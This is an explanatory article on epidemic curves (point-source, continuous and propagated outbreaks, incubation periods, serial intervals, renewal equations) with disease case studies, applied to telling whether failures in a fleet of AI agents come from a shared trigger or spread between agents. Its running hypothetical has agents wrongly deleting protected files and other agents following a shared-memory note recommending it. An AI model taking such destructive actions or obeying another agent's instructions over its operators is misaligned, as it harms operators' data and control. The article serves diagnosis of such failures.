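# Point-source and propagated outbreak curves as evidence of how AI agent failures spread

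## What is an epidemic curve, and what could it show about AI agents?

An epidemic curve is a bar chart that shows the number of cases in an outbreak by when each case began. Epidemiologists draw one early in an investigation because its shape gives a first idea of whether people caught the disease from a shared source or from one another. People who run AI agents can face the same question about failures among their agents. An AI agent is a running copy of an AI model that works through a task with tools such as a command line or an email account. A fleet is all the agents that one operator runs over the period under study.

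Suppose that one day all 200 agents in a fleet start deleting files they should have kept. A model update that morning may have caused each agent to fail separately, or one agent may have made the mistake and left a note recommending the deletion, which other agents read and followed. The operator needs to know which happened, because a faulty update calls for a rollback, while a mistake that spreads through notes calls for cutting the links between agents. Public health makes a similar distinction. *Introduction to Epidemiology*, a training manual from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), recommends isolating the infected person when a disease passes directly between people, and removing or decontaminating the food, water or object when one of these carries the disease.

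### Exposure, onset and the intervals between them

On the morning of 12 May 2021, students at two middle schools in rural Chongqing, China, ate rice noodles from the same manufacturer for breakfast. Li, Zou and colleagues (2023) reconstructed the outbreak in *A foodborne outbreak linked to Bacillus cereus at two middle schools*. Breakfast began at 6:50 and ended by 7:30. Exposure is the moment a person comes into contact with something that can cause the illness, which for each student was eating the noodles. Onset is the moment a case first shows the illness, whether or not anyone notices, and the first student's onset was at 7:25. The incubation period is the time from a person's exposure to that person's onset. It ranged from half an hour to four and a half hours, with a median of 2.2 hours. Onsets peaked between 8:00 and 8:30, and the last of the 198 cases had appeared by 11:00.

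The curve suggested a single exposure but did not show that the noodles were the source. To identify the source, the investigators compared people who had eaten the noodles with people who had not. Of the 804 people who had eaten them, 198 fell ill, while none of the 149 others did. Leftover noodles also tested positive for the bacterium.

Measles behaves differently because each patient can infect others. *Transmission Network of Measles During the Yamagata Outbreak in Japan, 2017* (Kobayashi and Nishiura, 2022) describes 60 cases that began with a traveller who returned from Bali, enrolled at a driving school and fell ill on 3 March. Contact tracing linked 25 cases directly to him and 15 more to those 25; for the remaining 19, the link was unknown. The time from the onset of one case to the onset of a case it caused is called the serial interval. It was 12 days for one of the people the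 traveller infected, and the average in this outbreak was 14.8 days. The curve has two main humps, one for the people the traveller infected and one for the people they infected.

An incubation period is measured in one patient, while a serial interval is measured between a patient and someone they infect. The two are easy to confuse for measles because they are similar in length. CDC gives the typical incubation period as 11 to 12 days, with a rash two to four days after the first symptoms. According to CDC's *Clinical Overview of Measles*, patients are contagious from four days before the rash until four days after it. A patient can therefore infect someone up to two days before feeling ill or as much as eight days afterwards, so the serial interval may be slightly shorter than the incubation period or much longer. Manuals often describe the waves of an outbreak as one incubation period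 apart, although the spacing is strictly the serial interval.

These intervals also affect how to draw the chart. CDC's *Lesson 4*, on displaying data, plots the number of cases against the time of onset and recommends, as a rule of thumb, bars about a quarter of the incubation period wide. The Chongqing investigators used half-hour bars, which fits the rule almost exactly. Bar width can change the shape of the curve. CDC's *Lesson 6*, on outbreak investigation, plots a single *Salmonella* outbreak, which followed a church fundraiser in Maryland, at several widths. The chart has three peaks with six-hour bars but only one with 24-hour bars.

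### Four textbook shapes

In a point-source outbreak, everyone is exposed to the same source within a short time. The curve rises steeply and falls more slowly. Cases begin at different times because some people take longer to fall ill than others, and the slow decline comes from those who take longest. Epiville's *SARS Outbreak Study 2*, a teaching exercise from Columbia University, attributes this variation to differences in intensity of exposure and immune response. In Chongqing, the busiest half hour was over by 8:30, yet the median incubation period implies that half the students fell ill after nine. All the cases should fall within one incubation period, a term the manuals use for the range between the shortest and longest incubation times. For hepatitis A, which takes 15 to 50 days, that range is 35 days.

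A continuous common-source outbreak also has one source, but people continue to be exposed to it for days, weeks or longer. Because people differ in when they are exposed as well as in how long they incubate the disease, the peak widens into a plateau. CDC's example is contaminated peanut butter in the United States, which people kept eating for months; cases rose gradually and then stayed level from mid-October to mid-December 2008. If the source comes and goes, the curve tends to be jagged.

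In a propagated outbreak, each wave of cases causes the next, so the textbook curve is a series of peaks, each taller than the last while the outbreak grows. A measles outbreak in Aberdeen, South Dakota, in 1970–71 had peaks about 11 days apart. According to CDC, such outbreaks usually fade after a few generations of cases, because too few susceptible people remain or because control measures start to work. CDC also acknowledges that few real outbreaks match the textbook curve.

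Mixed outbreaks begin with a common source and then spread from person to person. In August 1988, many of the 3,000 women at a music festival caught shigellosis, a bacterial infection of the gut, from a common source. Many fell ill only after returning home, and over the following weeks several state health departments found further generations of cases among people the festival-goers had infected. Bancroft's *Descriptive Epidemiology* gives Oregon trainees a similar example from a county fair, with 46 primary infections and 14 secondary ones.

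Interpreting any of these shapes requires knowing the incubation period, as two exercises in the CDC's manual show. In one, 21 children and workers at a day care centre develop shigellosis over six weeks. Shigellosis usually takes one to three days to appear, so a single exposure cannot account for six weeks of cases, and since no outside source is apparent, the natural explanation is spread between people. In the other, 36 people develop giardiasis, a parasitic infection, also over six weeks. Giardiasis can take 25 days or more to appear, and investigators traced these cases to a reservoir that the town used occasionally.

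### Agents, their channels and their logs

Epidemiologists use the word "agent" for the microbe or toxin that causes a disease. Here it means an agent instance, which is one running copy of an AI model with its own task, context and tools. The context is the text the copy is working from, including its instructions, its earlier steps and whatever it has read. Two instances of the same model have the same learned parameters, so they may well react alike to the same input, which makes a shared trigger plausible from the start. But each instance has its own context, so what one reads or concludes stays with it unless something carries it to another.

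A failure can pass between agents through several channels. An agent may send a message directly, as when a coordinating agent hands out subtasks and its workers report back. It may edit a file that others open later, such as a page of project instructions. Some fleets have a shared memory, a store of notes that agents write for later use, and a note can stay there long after its author has finished. Agents with web access can also post on public sites, where other operators' agents may read the post. The channel affects the timing, because a message usually reaches its recipient soon after it is sent, while a file or stored note exposes each reader only when that reader opens it. The serial intervals from a single bad note could therefore range from seconds to weeks.

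A log is a timestamped record of what the agents did. A good log identifies each instance and its model version, and includes the inputs it received, the text it produced, and each tool call with its result. In the example, the log would include the time of every delete command, which corresponds to the onset of a symptom. It might also include the time each agent opened the note that recommended deletion, which corresponds to infection. *Nonparametric serial interval estimation with uniform mixtures* notes that the time of an infection is usually harder to observe than the time of a symptom, so an operator whose log includes both can have better data than an epidemiologist.

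A log does not record causes, though. An agent that read the note at 10:02 and deleted files at 10:03 could have copied the mistake, but if it was also running the faulty update, it might have deleted them anyway. A log also doesn't usually cover what happens to a post after agents outside the fleet read it.

The operator can use the log to build a line listing, which is epidemiologists' term for a table with one row per case. For agents, the columns might be model version, launch time, onset and the shared files each agent had opened. The operator first needs a case definition, and CDC warns against the common mistake of including the suspected cause in it. If a case is "an agent that deleted protected files after the update", no agent on the old version can count as a case, so the update will appear to be the cause whether or not it was.

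| Term | In an outbreak of disease | In a fleet of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Case | A person who meets the definition of the illness | An agent instance that meets the definition of the failure |
| Exposure | Eating the noodles; sharing a room with a measles patient | Meeting the possible cause, such as a faulty instruction or another agent's message |
| Onset | First symptom | First sign of the failure, such as the first wrongful deletion |
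| Incubation period | Exposure to onset in one person | Exposure to onset in one agent |
| Serial interval | Onset in one patient to onset in a person whom that patient infected | Onset in one agent to onset in an agent whose failure it caused |
| Common source (for agents, shared trigger) | Contaminated food or water | A cause that reaches many agents independently, such as a model update |
| Transmission | Infection passing from person to person | One agent's output causing the failure in another |
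| Reproduction number (R) | Average number of people whom one patient infects | Average number of further cases that one case causes |
| Detection delay | Onset to diagnosis or report | Onset to the moment someone notices or records the failure |

The analogy with disease is weakest for onset, because agents have no symptoms such as fever and somebody must decide which logged event counts. The serial interval, the time from onset in one case to onset in the case it infects, also applies to agents. Among people it can be negative, when the infected person shows symptoms before the person who infected them. An agent could likewise pass on a bad instruction, such as one to delete files, and the recipient might act on it first.

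### The two hypotheses

The shared-trigger hypothesis is that the cases came from a cause that reached many agents independently of one another. In its pure form, no agent's output contributed to any other agent's failure. If the operator had stopped one of the 200 agents at dawn, that agent's files would have survived, and the other 199 agents would still have failed.

The transmission hypothesis is that the output of agents that had already failed caused the later cases. In its pure form, the first case or first few cases have some other cause, and every later case can be traced back to them. If this is right, the other agents would have kept their files if the operator had stopped the first ones in time.

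The reproduction number, which is the average number of new cases each case causes, also distinguishes a shared trigger from transmission. It is zero if a shared trigger caused every case. If transmission turned one case into 200, the number was well above one for part of the day and fell to zero by the end. Kobayashi and Nishiura estimated that in the Yamagata outbreak it was 25.3 for the traveller, 1.3 for the people he infected and less than 0.1 for the next generation.

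Both hypotheses can be true at once, each accounting for some of the cases. Suppose the update makes 120 agents delete files, and some of them write a note in shared memory that such files are safe to remove. Another 80 agents, still on the old version, read the note and delete files too. The music festival had the same pattern, and the useful question is how many cases each mechanism produced. Plotting the groups separately may help. In Epiville's invented outbreak of SARS, a viral lung disease, the cases come from an apartment complex and from a hospital that admitted one of its residents. Separate curves show the hospital cases as a second wave, which a single combined curve would blur. An operator could split the 200 agents by model version in the same way.

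The boundary between point-source and propagated outbreaks is less clear when one case reaches many others at the same time. *A susceptible cluster in a religious camp allowed 2018–2019 measles outbreak* (Kobayashi and Nishiura, 2026) describes a youth camp in Japan where one man infected 28 of the 53 other people attending. To estimate when they were infected, the paper treats the camp as a point-source outbreak, although the source was a patient. Similarly, an agent might write a bad instruction into a file that 199 other agents open at the start of their next task. By the definitions above, this is transmission, because one agent's output caused the other failures, but the curve would have a single peak. A sharp peak is therefore evidence that the agents met something at about the same time, but it doesn't show whether another agent wrote it.

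A peak can still help narrow down when the exposure happened. For an apparent point source, CDC advises counting back one average incubation period from the peak and one minimum incubation period from the earliest case, then looking for exposures around those two dates. In a hepatitis A outbreak at a Massachusetts sandwich shop in 2001, this method pointed to the first half of October, when an infected employee had been at work. No reference book lists incubation periods for agent failures, so an operator would have to estimate them, perhaps by giving the suspected instruction to test copies of the agent and measuring how long they take to fail.

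Cases that stand apart from the rest are worth examining separately. An early case may be the origin of the outbreak, an unrelated case, or someone exposed to the common source before everyone else, such as a cook who tastes a dish before the picnic. If one agent deleted files an hour before the other 199, it could have written the note or just received the update first. The operator would have to read its log to find out.

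## Why does a shared trigger give one peak and transmission a series of waves?

If a shared trigger causes the failures, each onset comes one incubation period after the exposure, so a short burst of exposures gives one peak. If agents pass the failure on, each generation adds another serial interval, and a case in the tenth generation comes ten serial intervals after the first case. This gives a series of peaks, but each is wider than the last, and eventually they run together.

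### A shared trigger adds one delay

Suppose that the faulty update reaches the 200 agents between 9:00 and 9:40, and that each agent then works for a while before it first deletes a protected file. To predict the epidemic curve, take the agents that received the update in a given minute and spread them over the following minutes according to the distribution of incubation periods. Then do the same for every other minute of the rollout and add up the results. Mathematicians call this operation a convolution:

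c(t) = N ∫ e(u) f(t − u) du

Here c(t) is the rate of onsets at time t, N is the number of cases, e(u) is the distribution of exposure times and f is the distribution of incubation periods.

The width of the curve depends on the spread of the exposure times and the spread of the incubation periods. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. If an agent's incubation period does not depend on when it received the update, the variance of the onset times is the variance of the exposure times plus that of the incubation periods. A steady 40-minute rollout has a standard deviation of about 12 minutes. If the incubation periods have a standard deviation of 40 minutes, the standard deviation of the onset times is about 42 minutes, so the rollout hardly widens the peak. An eight-hour rollout has a standard deviation of 139 minutes, which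 would dominate the sum and flatten the peak into a plateau. If the update went out in two bursts many hours apart, the curve would have two peaks, even though no agent had influenced another.

*Early efforts in modeling the incubation period of infectious diseases* (Nishiura, 2007) describes a 1919 study of influenza on 92 voyages from Australian ports, by the physician Anderson McKendrick and a co-author. Sixty-four people fell ill on the first day at sea, 17 on the second, five on the third, two on the fourth and none after that. McKendrick and his co-author assumed that everyone had caught the disease ashore, so anyone who fell ill on the fourth day must have had an incubation period of at least three days. The decline in cases therefore showed how common the longer incubation periods were, and McKendrick estimated a mean of 32.7 hours. Nishiura thinks this estimate is slightly too low,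 because the model allowed for exposure at any time before departure, however long before. The same reasoning applies when an operator withdraws a bad instruction. Agents that have already read it will go on failing for up to one maximum incubation period, so new cases during that time do not show that the failure is spreading.

The steep rise and long tail reflect a skew in incubation periods. On 17 March 1914, guests at a church dinner in Hanford, California, ate spaghetti prepared by a woman who carried typhoid without symptoms. According to *Evolutionary dynamics of incubation periods*, 93 people fell ill between 3 and 29 days later, most commonly after 6, so the first case came 3 days before the peak and the last came 23 days after it.

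Sartwell (1950), in *The Distribution of Incubation Periods of Infectious Disease*, found a similar pattern in twelve diseases, with median incubation periods from 2.3 hours for bacterial food poisoning to 105 days for serum hepatitis. The logarithm of the incubation period was close to a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, so the incubation period itself was roughly lognormal. In a lognormal distribution, a case is as likely to take less than half the median time as more than twice the median time. Half the median is closer to the median than double is, so the early cases bunch together and the late ones spread out.

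Two numbers describe such a distribution: the median and what Sartwell called the dispersion factor. As *Incubation periods of viral gastroenteritis* explains, about two-thirds of cases fall between the median divided by this factor and the median multiplied by it. If a faulty update had a median incubation period of 60 minutes and a dispersion factor of 1.5, about two-thirds of the agents would fail between 40 and 90 minutes after receiving it. Failures would peak at 51 minutes and about 95 per cent would occur between 27 and 135 minutes, so the rise would take less than half an hour and the decline nearly an hour and a half.

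In all but one of Sartwell's series, the dispersion factor ranged from 1.14 for chickenpox to 1.58 for typhoid. It did not depend on the median incubation period, so a disease that takes twice as long to appear tends to have a peak about twice as wide. At 1.14 the curve is almost symmetrical, so a peak without a long tail can still come from a shared trigger.

The lognormal shape has been observed repeatedly, but its cause is uncertain. One common explanation is that several independent factors, such as the dose and how fast the microbe multiplies, each lengthen or shorten the incubation period by some proportion. Nishiura concludes that nobody has fully established the lognormal assumption, and recommends comparing it with other distributions. The comparison matters more for agents, because their incubation periods depend on how their tasks are arranged. If every agent reaches the faulty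 step after about the same amount of work, the peak could be narrow and symmetrical.

### Transmission adds a delay for each generation

When cases cause further cases, the number of new cases depends on how many there were earlier. Epidemiologists describe this with the renewal equation, which *Renewal equations for vector-borne diseases* (2024) gives as:

i(t) = R(t) ∫ i(t − τ) w(τ) dτ

Here i(t) is the rate of new infections at time t, R is the reproduction number, and w is the distribution of the generation time, which is the time from one infection to an infection it causes. The integral is another convolution, but the curve i appears on both sides of the equation because current infections cause later ones. Researchers often use the serial interval in place of the generation time, and the equation then describes onsets.

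Suppose that one agent fails at 9:00 and that each case causes two more on average. A quarter of the serial intervals are 50 minutes long, half are 60 minutes and a quarter are 70 minutes. The equation then gives a first generation of two cases on average, with half a case at 9:50, one at 10:00 and half a case at 10:10. Applying it again gives a second generation of four cases on average, centred on 11:00. This second wave lasts from 10:40 to 11:20, twice as long as the first.

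If the serial interval has mean m and standard deviation s, generation n is centred at n × m after the first onset. The variances of the n intervals add to n × s², so the generation's standard deviation is s√n. The waves therefore stay m apart, but each is wider than the one before. They also become more bell-shaped, whatever the distribution of the serial interval, as sums of many independent delays generally do.

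*Assessing dengue control in Tokyo, 2014* splits the serial interval into the time from one person's onset to the infection of another person, by way of a mosquito, and the second person's incubation period. For agents, the corresponding parts are the wait until another agent reads the bad note and the time that agent then takes to fail. If the wait has a standard deviation of 8 minutes and the incubation period has one of 6 minutes, then s is 10 minutes. Both parts must be regular for s to be small.

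The formula s√n also assumes that successive serial intervals in a chain are independent. They are independent if each wait starts at the previous agent's onset, for example because other agents copy the deletion itself. But an agent might pass on the instruction some time after reading it, whether or not it has deleted anything. An unusually late onset would then lengthen one serial interval and shorten the next, and the waves would widen more slowly than the formula predicts. Lehtinen, Ashcroft and Bonhoeffer (2021), in *On the relationship between serial interval, infectiousness profile and generation time*, show that different assumptions about how infectiousness relates to symptoms give generation times with the same mean but different variances.

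### When the waves merge

Two neighbouring waves are distinct if there is a dip between them. A bell curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its centre and upwards further out. For two waves of equal size and width, the total therefore dips at the midpoint only if the midpoint is more than one standard deviation from each centre. The midpoint is m/2 from each centre, and the standard deviation is about s√n. The waves therefore stay distinct only while m/2 is greater than s√n, which gives the rule of thumb:

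n < (m / 2s)²

If the mean serial interval is 60 minutes and s is 10 minutes, the limit is 3², so about nine waves are visible. If s is 30 minutes instead, the limit is one, and even the first two waves merge. The curve then rises to a steady level, assuming that each case causes one more on average.

| Generation | Centre of wave | Standard deviation if s = 10 | Height of peak if s = 10, relative to the average level | Standard deviation if s = 30 |
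|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 min | 10 min | 2.4 times | 30 min |
| 2 | 120 min | 14 min | 1.7 times | 42 min |
| 4 | 240 min | 20 min | 1.2 times | 60 min |
| 9 | 540 min | 30 min | 1.01 times | 90 min |

The peak heights show that the rule counts some waves that would be hard to see. The ninth wave rises only about one per cent above the average level, so detecting it would take tens of thousands of cases. Even the fifth rises only 13 per cent above it. If 200 cases were divided equally among five waves, chance variation would probably hide the dips after the second or third wave. The rule is best read as an upper limit on the number of waves, which may become too faint to see well before that limit.

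The rule fits the measles outbreak in Yamagata, where the serial interval averaged about 15 days. Kobayashi and Nishiura put its standard deviation at about three days, so the limit is about six waves, and the outbreak ended before producing that many. They attribute the visible generations to the small variance of the serial interval relative to its mean.

*The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations* (2025) simulates infections in three age groups, with a standard deviation of 3.3 days in the generation time. When the mean was around 15 days, which makes the distribution relatively narrow, the number of infections oscillated substantially before settling down, especially if the generation time differed between age groups. When the mean was around five days, which makes it relatively wide, the curve soon became smooth. The paper leaves these oscillations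 for further work, but the rule accounts for the difference, since it gives a limit of about five waves for a mean of 15.3 days and less than one for a mean of 5.1. The paper finds that outbreaks generally settle into smooth growth or decline, but it identifies an exception when each infection comes exactly the same number of days after the one that caused it, so that s is zero and the waves never merge.

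### Why transmission often produces no waves

The rule assumes that neighbouring waves are about the same size. If R is above one, each wave is larger than the last, and its early cases fill in the dip before it. With a mean serial interval of 60 minutes and a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the limit falls from nine waves to about five if each wave is twice the size of the last, and to about four if each is three times the size.

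Because cases grow from wave to wave, the early waves, which are the most distinct, also contain the fewest cases. If one agent fails and R is two, the first three waves have two, four and eight cases, too few to show a shape. The sixth has 64 cases, but by then the dips between waves have gone. The wave sizes in Yamagata were unusually favourable because the traveller alone caused a large first wave and R then fell close to one, so the second wave was about as large.

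In many standard epidemic models, waves cannot appear. In the simplest of these, which descend from McKendrick's later work with William Kermack, an infected person infects others at a constant rate and has a constant chance of recovering, however long the infection has lasted. *Modeling the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) discusses the exponential distribution of generation times in such a model. The standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean, so the limit is a quarter of a wave. The model produces a smooth hump, which rises while there are plenty of people left to infect and falls as they run out.

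Modellers can make the delay more regular by dividing it into successive stages. With k equal stages, s is m/√k and the limit is k/4, so even four stages are not enough to separate the first two waves. The distribution that Kobayashi and Nishiura fitted to the measles data corresponds to about 24 stages, which again gives a limit of six. *On the Equivalence of Instantaneous and Mechanistic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) points out that choosing a generation interval already assumes a model of how the disease progresses. A smooth hump in a simulation may therefore reflect only the modeller's choice of timing. Agents that open a shared memory at random moments would resemble the constant-rate model, because the standard deviation of the wait before each reading would be about equal to its mean.

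An outbreak can also run out of unaffected agents before several waves form. *Infectious Disease Horizon in Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2026) includes the number of susceptible people as a factor in the renewal equation, so each case causes fewer new ones as that number falls. In a fleet of 200, one agent that causes 25 failures leaves 174 agents unaffected. If each of those 25 then exposes 25 agents at random, almost all the rest will fail in the next generation. The curve would have a small wave followed by a very large one, and if s were 30 minutes, the small wave would merge into the rise of the large one.

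Competition between infected agents also brings the waves closer together. *Generation interval contraction and epidemic data analysis* (2007) shows that the average generation interval becomes shorter when more infected people could infect the same susceptible person, because the first to make contact causes the infection. Suppose an agent comes across any particular bad note after a random wait averaging 60 minutes. With ten such notes, it comes across the first after an average of six minutes. Serial intervals measured early in an outbreak would then overstate the spacing of later waves.

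A fast outbreak of this kind can produce almost the same curve as a shared trigger. Suppose one agent in the fleet of 200 fails at 9:00, the number of failed agents at first doubles every ten minutes, and each failed agent keeps spreading the bad instruction to others at random. In the standard model of this process, half the fleet has failed by 10:16, and the middle 80 per cent of onsets fall within 63 minutes. Suppose instead that every agent receives a faulty update at 9:00, and that the incubation period has a median of 76 minutes and a dispersion factor of 1.37, which is well within the range Sartwell found for diseases. Half the fleet has again failed by 10:16, and the middle 80 per cent of onsets again fall within 63 minutes. With ten-minute bars and 200 cases, an operator would struggle to tell the two curves apart by eye, although a formal test on the onset times might do better.

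Transmission produces regular waves only if the serial interval is narrow, with a standard deviation well below half the mean, and even then rapid growth or a small fleet can hide them. Variable delays in detecting cases widen each wave further. The absence of waves is therefore weak evidence against transmission. Suppose an operator considers a shared trigger and transmission equally likely, and expects waves in one out of five transmitted outbreaks but never from a shared trigger. Seeing no waves should then move the odds only to five to four in favour of a shared trigger. If tests had shown that the fleet's serial interval was narrow, and the operator expected waves in nine out of ten transmitted outbreaks, the odds would be ten to one.

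## How well does the shape of the curve work for human disease?

The method works well for measles, because the serial interval is regular enough to keep the early waves apart. CDC's chart of the Aberdeen measles outbreak runs from 15 October 1970 to 16 January 1971 and shows peaks 11 days apart. Bancroft marks an interval of ten days on a similar curve. If all the patients in Aberdeen had caught measles on one occasion, most cases would have appeared 11 or 12 days later. Instead, cases continued for three months, long enough for eight intervals of 11 days. An outside source could have produced peaks 11 days apart only by exposing a new group of people every 11 days.

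CDC chose Aberdeen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often real curves look like that. The 2003 SARS outbreak at National Taiwan University Hospital is a better test, because investigators could compare when people fell ill with where the beds were. According to *SARS in Hospital Emergency Room*, five people fell ill between 29 April and 1 May, 14 more from 4 May and another 12 from 11 May, so the clusters began five and seven days apart. The first cluster involved three neighbouring beds. The second involved four beds nearby and a fifth more than three metres away, but none of the ten beds behind a half wall. Everyone in the third cluster was a healthcare worker. Both the timing and the locations suggested that the disease spread from person to person.

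### One release and six weeks of anthrax

In April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began falling ill with anthrax, a bacterial disease that mainly affects grazing animals. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while US agencies suspected that a military laboratory had released spores into the air. At meetings with American specialists in 1988, two Soviet physicians described 96 cases with onsets from 4 April to 18 May 1979. They attributed 79 to eating meat and 17 to infection through the skin. Four of the scientists who later investigated the outbreak attended the meetings and thought the account was plausible but needed more evidence.

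The timing of the cases is consistent with contaminated meat. Researchers at the time estimated, from very limited data, that anthrax appears two to six days after a person inhales the spores. A single release should then have produced all its cases within a week, whereas meat that stayed on sale could have kept infecting people until May. CDC's method of counting back from the curve would have supported the same conclusion. Counting back two days from the earliest case gives 2 April, but counting back four days from the peak gives 7 or 8 April, which suggests that exposure continued for several days.

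Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues settled the matter mainly with a map, in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so they gathered data on 77 patients, 66 of whom had died, from a compensation list, interviews, gravestones and pathologists' notes. They worked out where 66 of the 77 patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty of these were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from a military microbiology facility to the edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Autopsies showed that the patients who died had inhaled the bacterium.

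The weather and the patients' movements gave the date as Monday 2 April. Five patients who lived and worked outside the affected strip of the city had attended military reserve classes inside it, starting that day. Between then and the first recorded human onset, the wind blew along the strip only on that Monday. It seldom blew that way during the rest of April.

Counting from the release on 2 April, the most common incubation period was nine to ten days, and the last onset came after 43 days. Of the 58 patients with an exact onset date in the paper's table, only 11 fell ill within six days. The paper estimates missing onset dates from the dates of death, which gives 28, 20, 6, 4, 2 and 2 fatal cases beginning in successive weeks. The curve has the steep rise and long tail of a point source, but it is more spread out than anyone would have expected from the accepted incubation period.

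The long incubation periods depend on the release date, so they are not independent evidence for it. However, experiments on monkeys had found incubation periods of two to about 90 days, and spores that survived in the lungs for weeks. Viktor Romanenko, a public health researcher in Sverdlovsk, recalled in the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought* that he had known immediately from the pattern and timing of the cases that the source was airborne and a one-time event.

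### A point source inside a propagated epidemic

SARS spread from person to person in Hong Kong for months in 2003. *Epidemiology of the outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* describes several peaks in the citywide curve, the highest from 24 to 28 March. That peak came from Amoy Gardens, a private estate of 19 blocks and about 19,000 residents. In all, 329 residents caught the disease and 42 died, according to the SARS Expert Committee's *SARS in Hong Kong*.

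Block E had 41 per cent of the cases. Its cases came early, and the Hong Kong Department of Health's *Outbreak of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS) at Amoy Gardens, Kowloon Bay* (2003) describes their distribution as the point-source type. Cases in other blocks began three days later and were more spread out. The contact histories also suggested a shared source. When officials visited Block E on 26 March, the affected households did not know each other and shared no activities. In a later survey, only 4 per cent of patients reported contact with someone who had SARS. Investigators therefore looked into the water supply, rubbish, lifts, sewers, pests and a nearby construction site.

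Investigators suspected the drains because cases in Block E were concentrated in flats that shared a waste pipe. Flats with the same number sit above one another on one pipe, and 73 per cent of people in the flats numbered 8 and 42 per cent in those numbered 7 fell ill. Many bathroom floor drains had lost the water seal that keeps air in the pipe from entering the room. In one flat, investigators showed that switching on the exhaust fan drew air up through the drain. Droplets of sewage could enter a bathroom this way, pass out through the fan and rise through the narrow shaft between the flats.

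The virus in the sewage probably came from a patient. A 33-year-old man with SARS and diarrhoea had stayed at his brother's flat in Block E on 14 and 19 March. Genetic sequencing later showed that his virus closely resembled the strains at Amoy Gardens and at the hospital that treated him. *Viral Load Distribution in SARS Outbreak* reports that patients who lived nearer to him had more virus in their samples. If this account is right, the sharp peak came from transmission through the plumbing. One investigator instead proposed in the *Lancet* that rats had carried the virus.

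It is still unclear how many generations of cases the peak contains. The Hong Kong Department of Health thought the man had first infected a small group, and the virus then reached the rest of the block through sewage, personal contact and shared lifts and stairs. *Estimating the Epidemic Size of Superspreading Coronavirus Outbreaks in Real Time*, a later modelling paper, assumes instead that everyone was exposed on 19 March. The three-day gap before cases appeared in other blocks does not settle the question. It is shorter than the gaps between clusters at the Taiwanese hospital, so some residents of those blocks may have caught the virus at about the same time as people in Block E.

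The evidence for later spread within Block E is clearer. Five more residents fell ill between 1 and 15 April, and three of them lived with earlier patients. The authorities isolated the residents of Block E and disinfected the drains. If they had assumed the outbreak came only from a point source, they might have cleaned the building and left infected residents free to pass the virus on.

### A shared meal and then the household

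Norovirus, which causes vomiting and diarrhoea, often spreads through food first and then between people. In December 2009, health authorities in North Carolina received more than 200 calls from people who had fallen ill after eating at one restaurant. Investigators counted 177 cases that began between 11 and 23 December, with a median incubation period of 25 hours. A single meal could not explain cases spread over 13 days, but the curve did not show whether the restaurant had kept serving contaminated food or people had infected one another.

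Meal histories suggested that food was the source, since the odds of having eaten steamed oysters were 12 times as high among ill diners as among healthy ones. No staff had reported being ill, and the eight employees who gave samples tested negative. The restaurant stopped serving the suspect oysters on 21 December, and no diner fell ill after the 23rd. Laboratory tests found no norovirus in the oysters, but the most suspect batch was no longer available to test.

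The illness also spread within households, but the curve left those cases out because the case definition required a person to have eaten at the restaurant. Investigators interviewed 41 households and found that 10 of the 70 people who had not eaten there fell ill, typically three days after the first case in their home. At the same rate per diner, all 177 diners would account for at least 37 household cases. Including these cases would probably not have produced a second peak, because many would have occurred while diners were still falling ill.

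The proportion infected at home may be higher in other outbreaks. *Household Transmission of Gastroenteritis* cites an estimate that 20 per cent of family members were infected after a foodborne norovirus outbreak among people attending day care. According to *Two Epidemiologic Patterns of Norovirus Outbreaks*, investigators in England and Wales classified 93 outbreaks between 1992 and 2000 as foodborne and another 91 as foodborne followed by spread between people. About half of the outbreaks that began with food therefore also spread between people.

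Even a single peak after a meal does not prove that the food was the original source. *Multiple Modes of Transmission During a Thanksgiving Day Norovirus Outbreak* (Brennan, Cavallo and colleagues, 2018) describes 36 cases among people who ate at a Tennessee restaurant on 23 November 2017. About half of those with a known onset fell ill the next day, and the only dish associated with illness was pecan pie. But a customer had vomited in the restaurant at about noon, and an employee had cleaned up and then served food. People seated between 11 a.m. and 1 p.m. had six times the odds of falling ill, and the association with the pie was no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusted for seating time. As at the Japanese youth camp, the source of this point-source outbreak was an infected person.

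### Has anyone measured the accuracy?

The manuals make modest claims for the method. CDC warns that overlapping waves may hide later peaks in a propagated outbreak, and says only that a curve gives "a general sense" of how a disease is spreading. No published study appears to have tested how often epidemiologists or an algorithm correctly classify curves from shape alone, using outbreaks whose causes were established independently.

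*Selection Tool for Foodborne Norovirus Outbreaks* (Verhoef, Kroneman and colleagues, 2009) comes closest to measuring how well the shape of the curve works. It analysed reports from nine European countries, some of which recorded whether the outbreak had a point source. In the half of the data used to build the model, 43 of 103 foodborne outbreaks and 3 of 245 others were recorded as having one. A point-source label therefore multiplied the odds that an outbreak was foodborne by about 34. Its absence reduced those odds only to about 60 per cent of their previous value, because more than half of the foodborne outbreaks lacked the label.

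These figures probably overstate how well the curve works. Investigators had confirmed the role of food in only 24 of the 224 foodborne outbreaks in the full data. They classified the rest as probably foodborne from descriptive evidence, which may have included the curve. The same problem would affect a test based on the Beijing records in *Epidemiologic Trends, Genetic Diversity, and Risk Factors of Norovirus Outbreaks in Beijing*, because experts there decide how an outbreak spread from interviews, hygiene inspections, laboratory results and the curve together. The European comparison also groups outbreaks by whether they were foodborne rather than by the shape of their curves. A restaurant that serves contaminated oysters for two weeks causes a foodborne outbreak without a point-source curve.

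Verhoef and colleagues did not use the curve in their final model, which relied mainly on the setting, the number of cases and the type of norovirus. The model correctly identified 80 per cent of foodborne outbreaks and wrongly classed 14 per cent of the others as foodborne. A restaurant setting was especially informative. In the half of the data used to build the model, 36 foodborne outbreaks and only one other outbreak occurred in restaurants.

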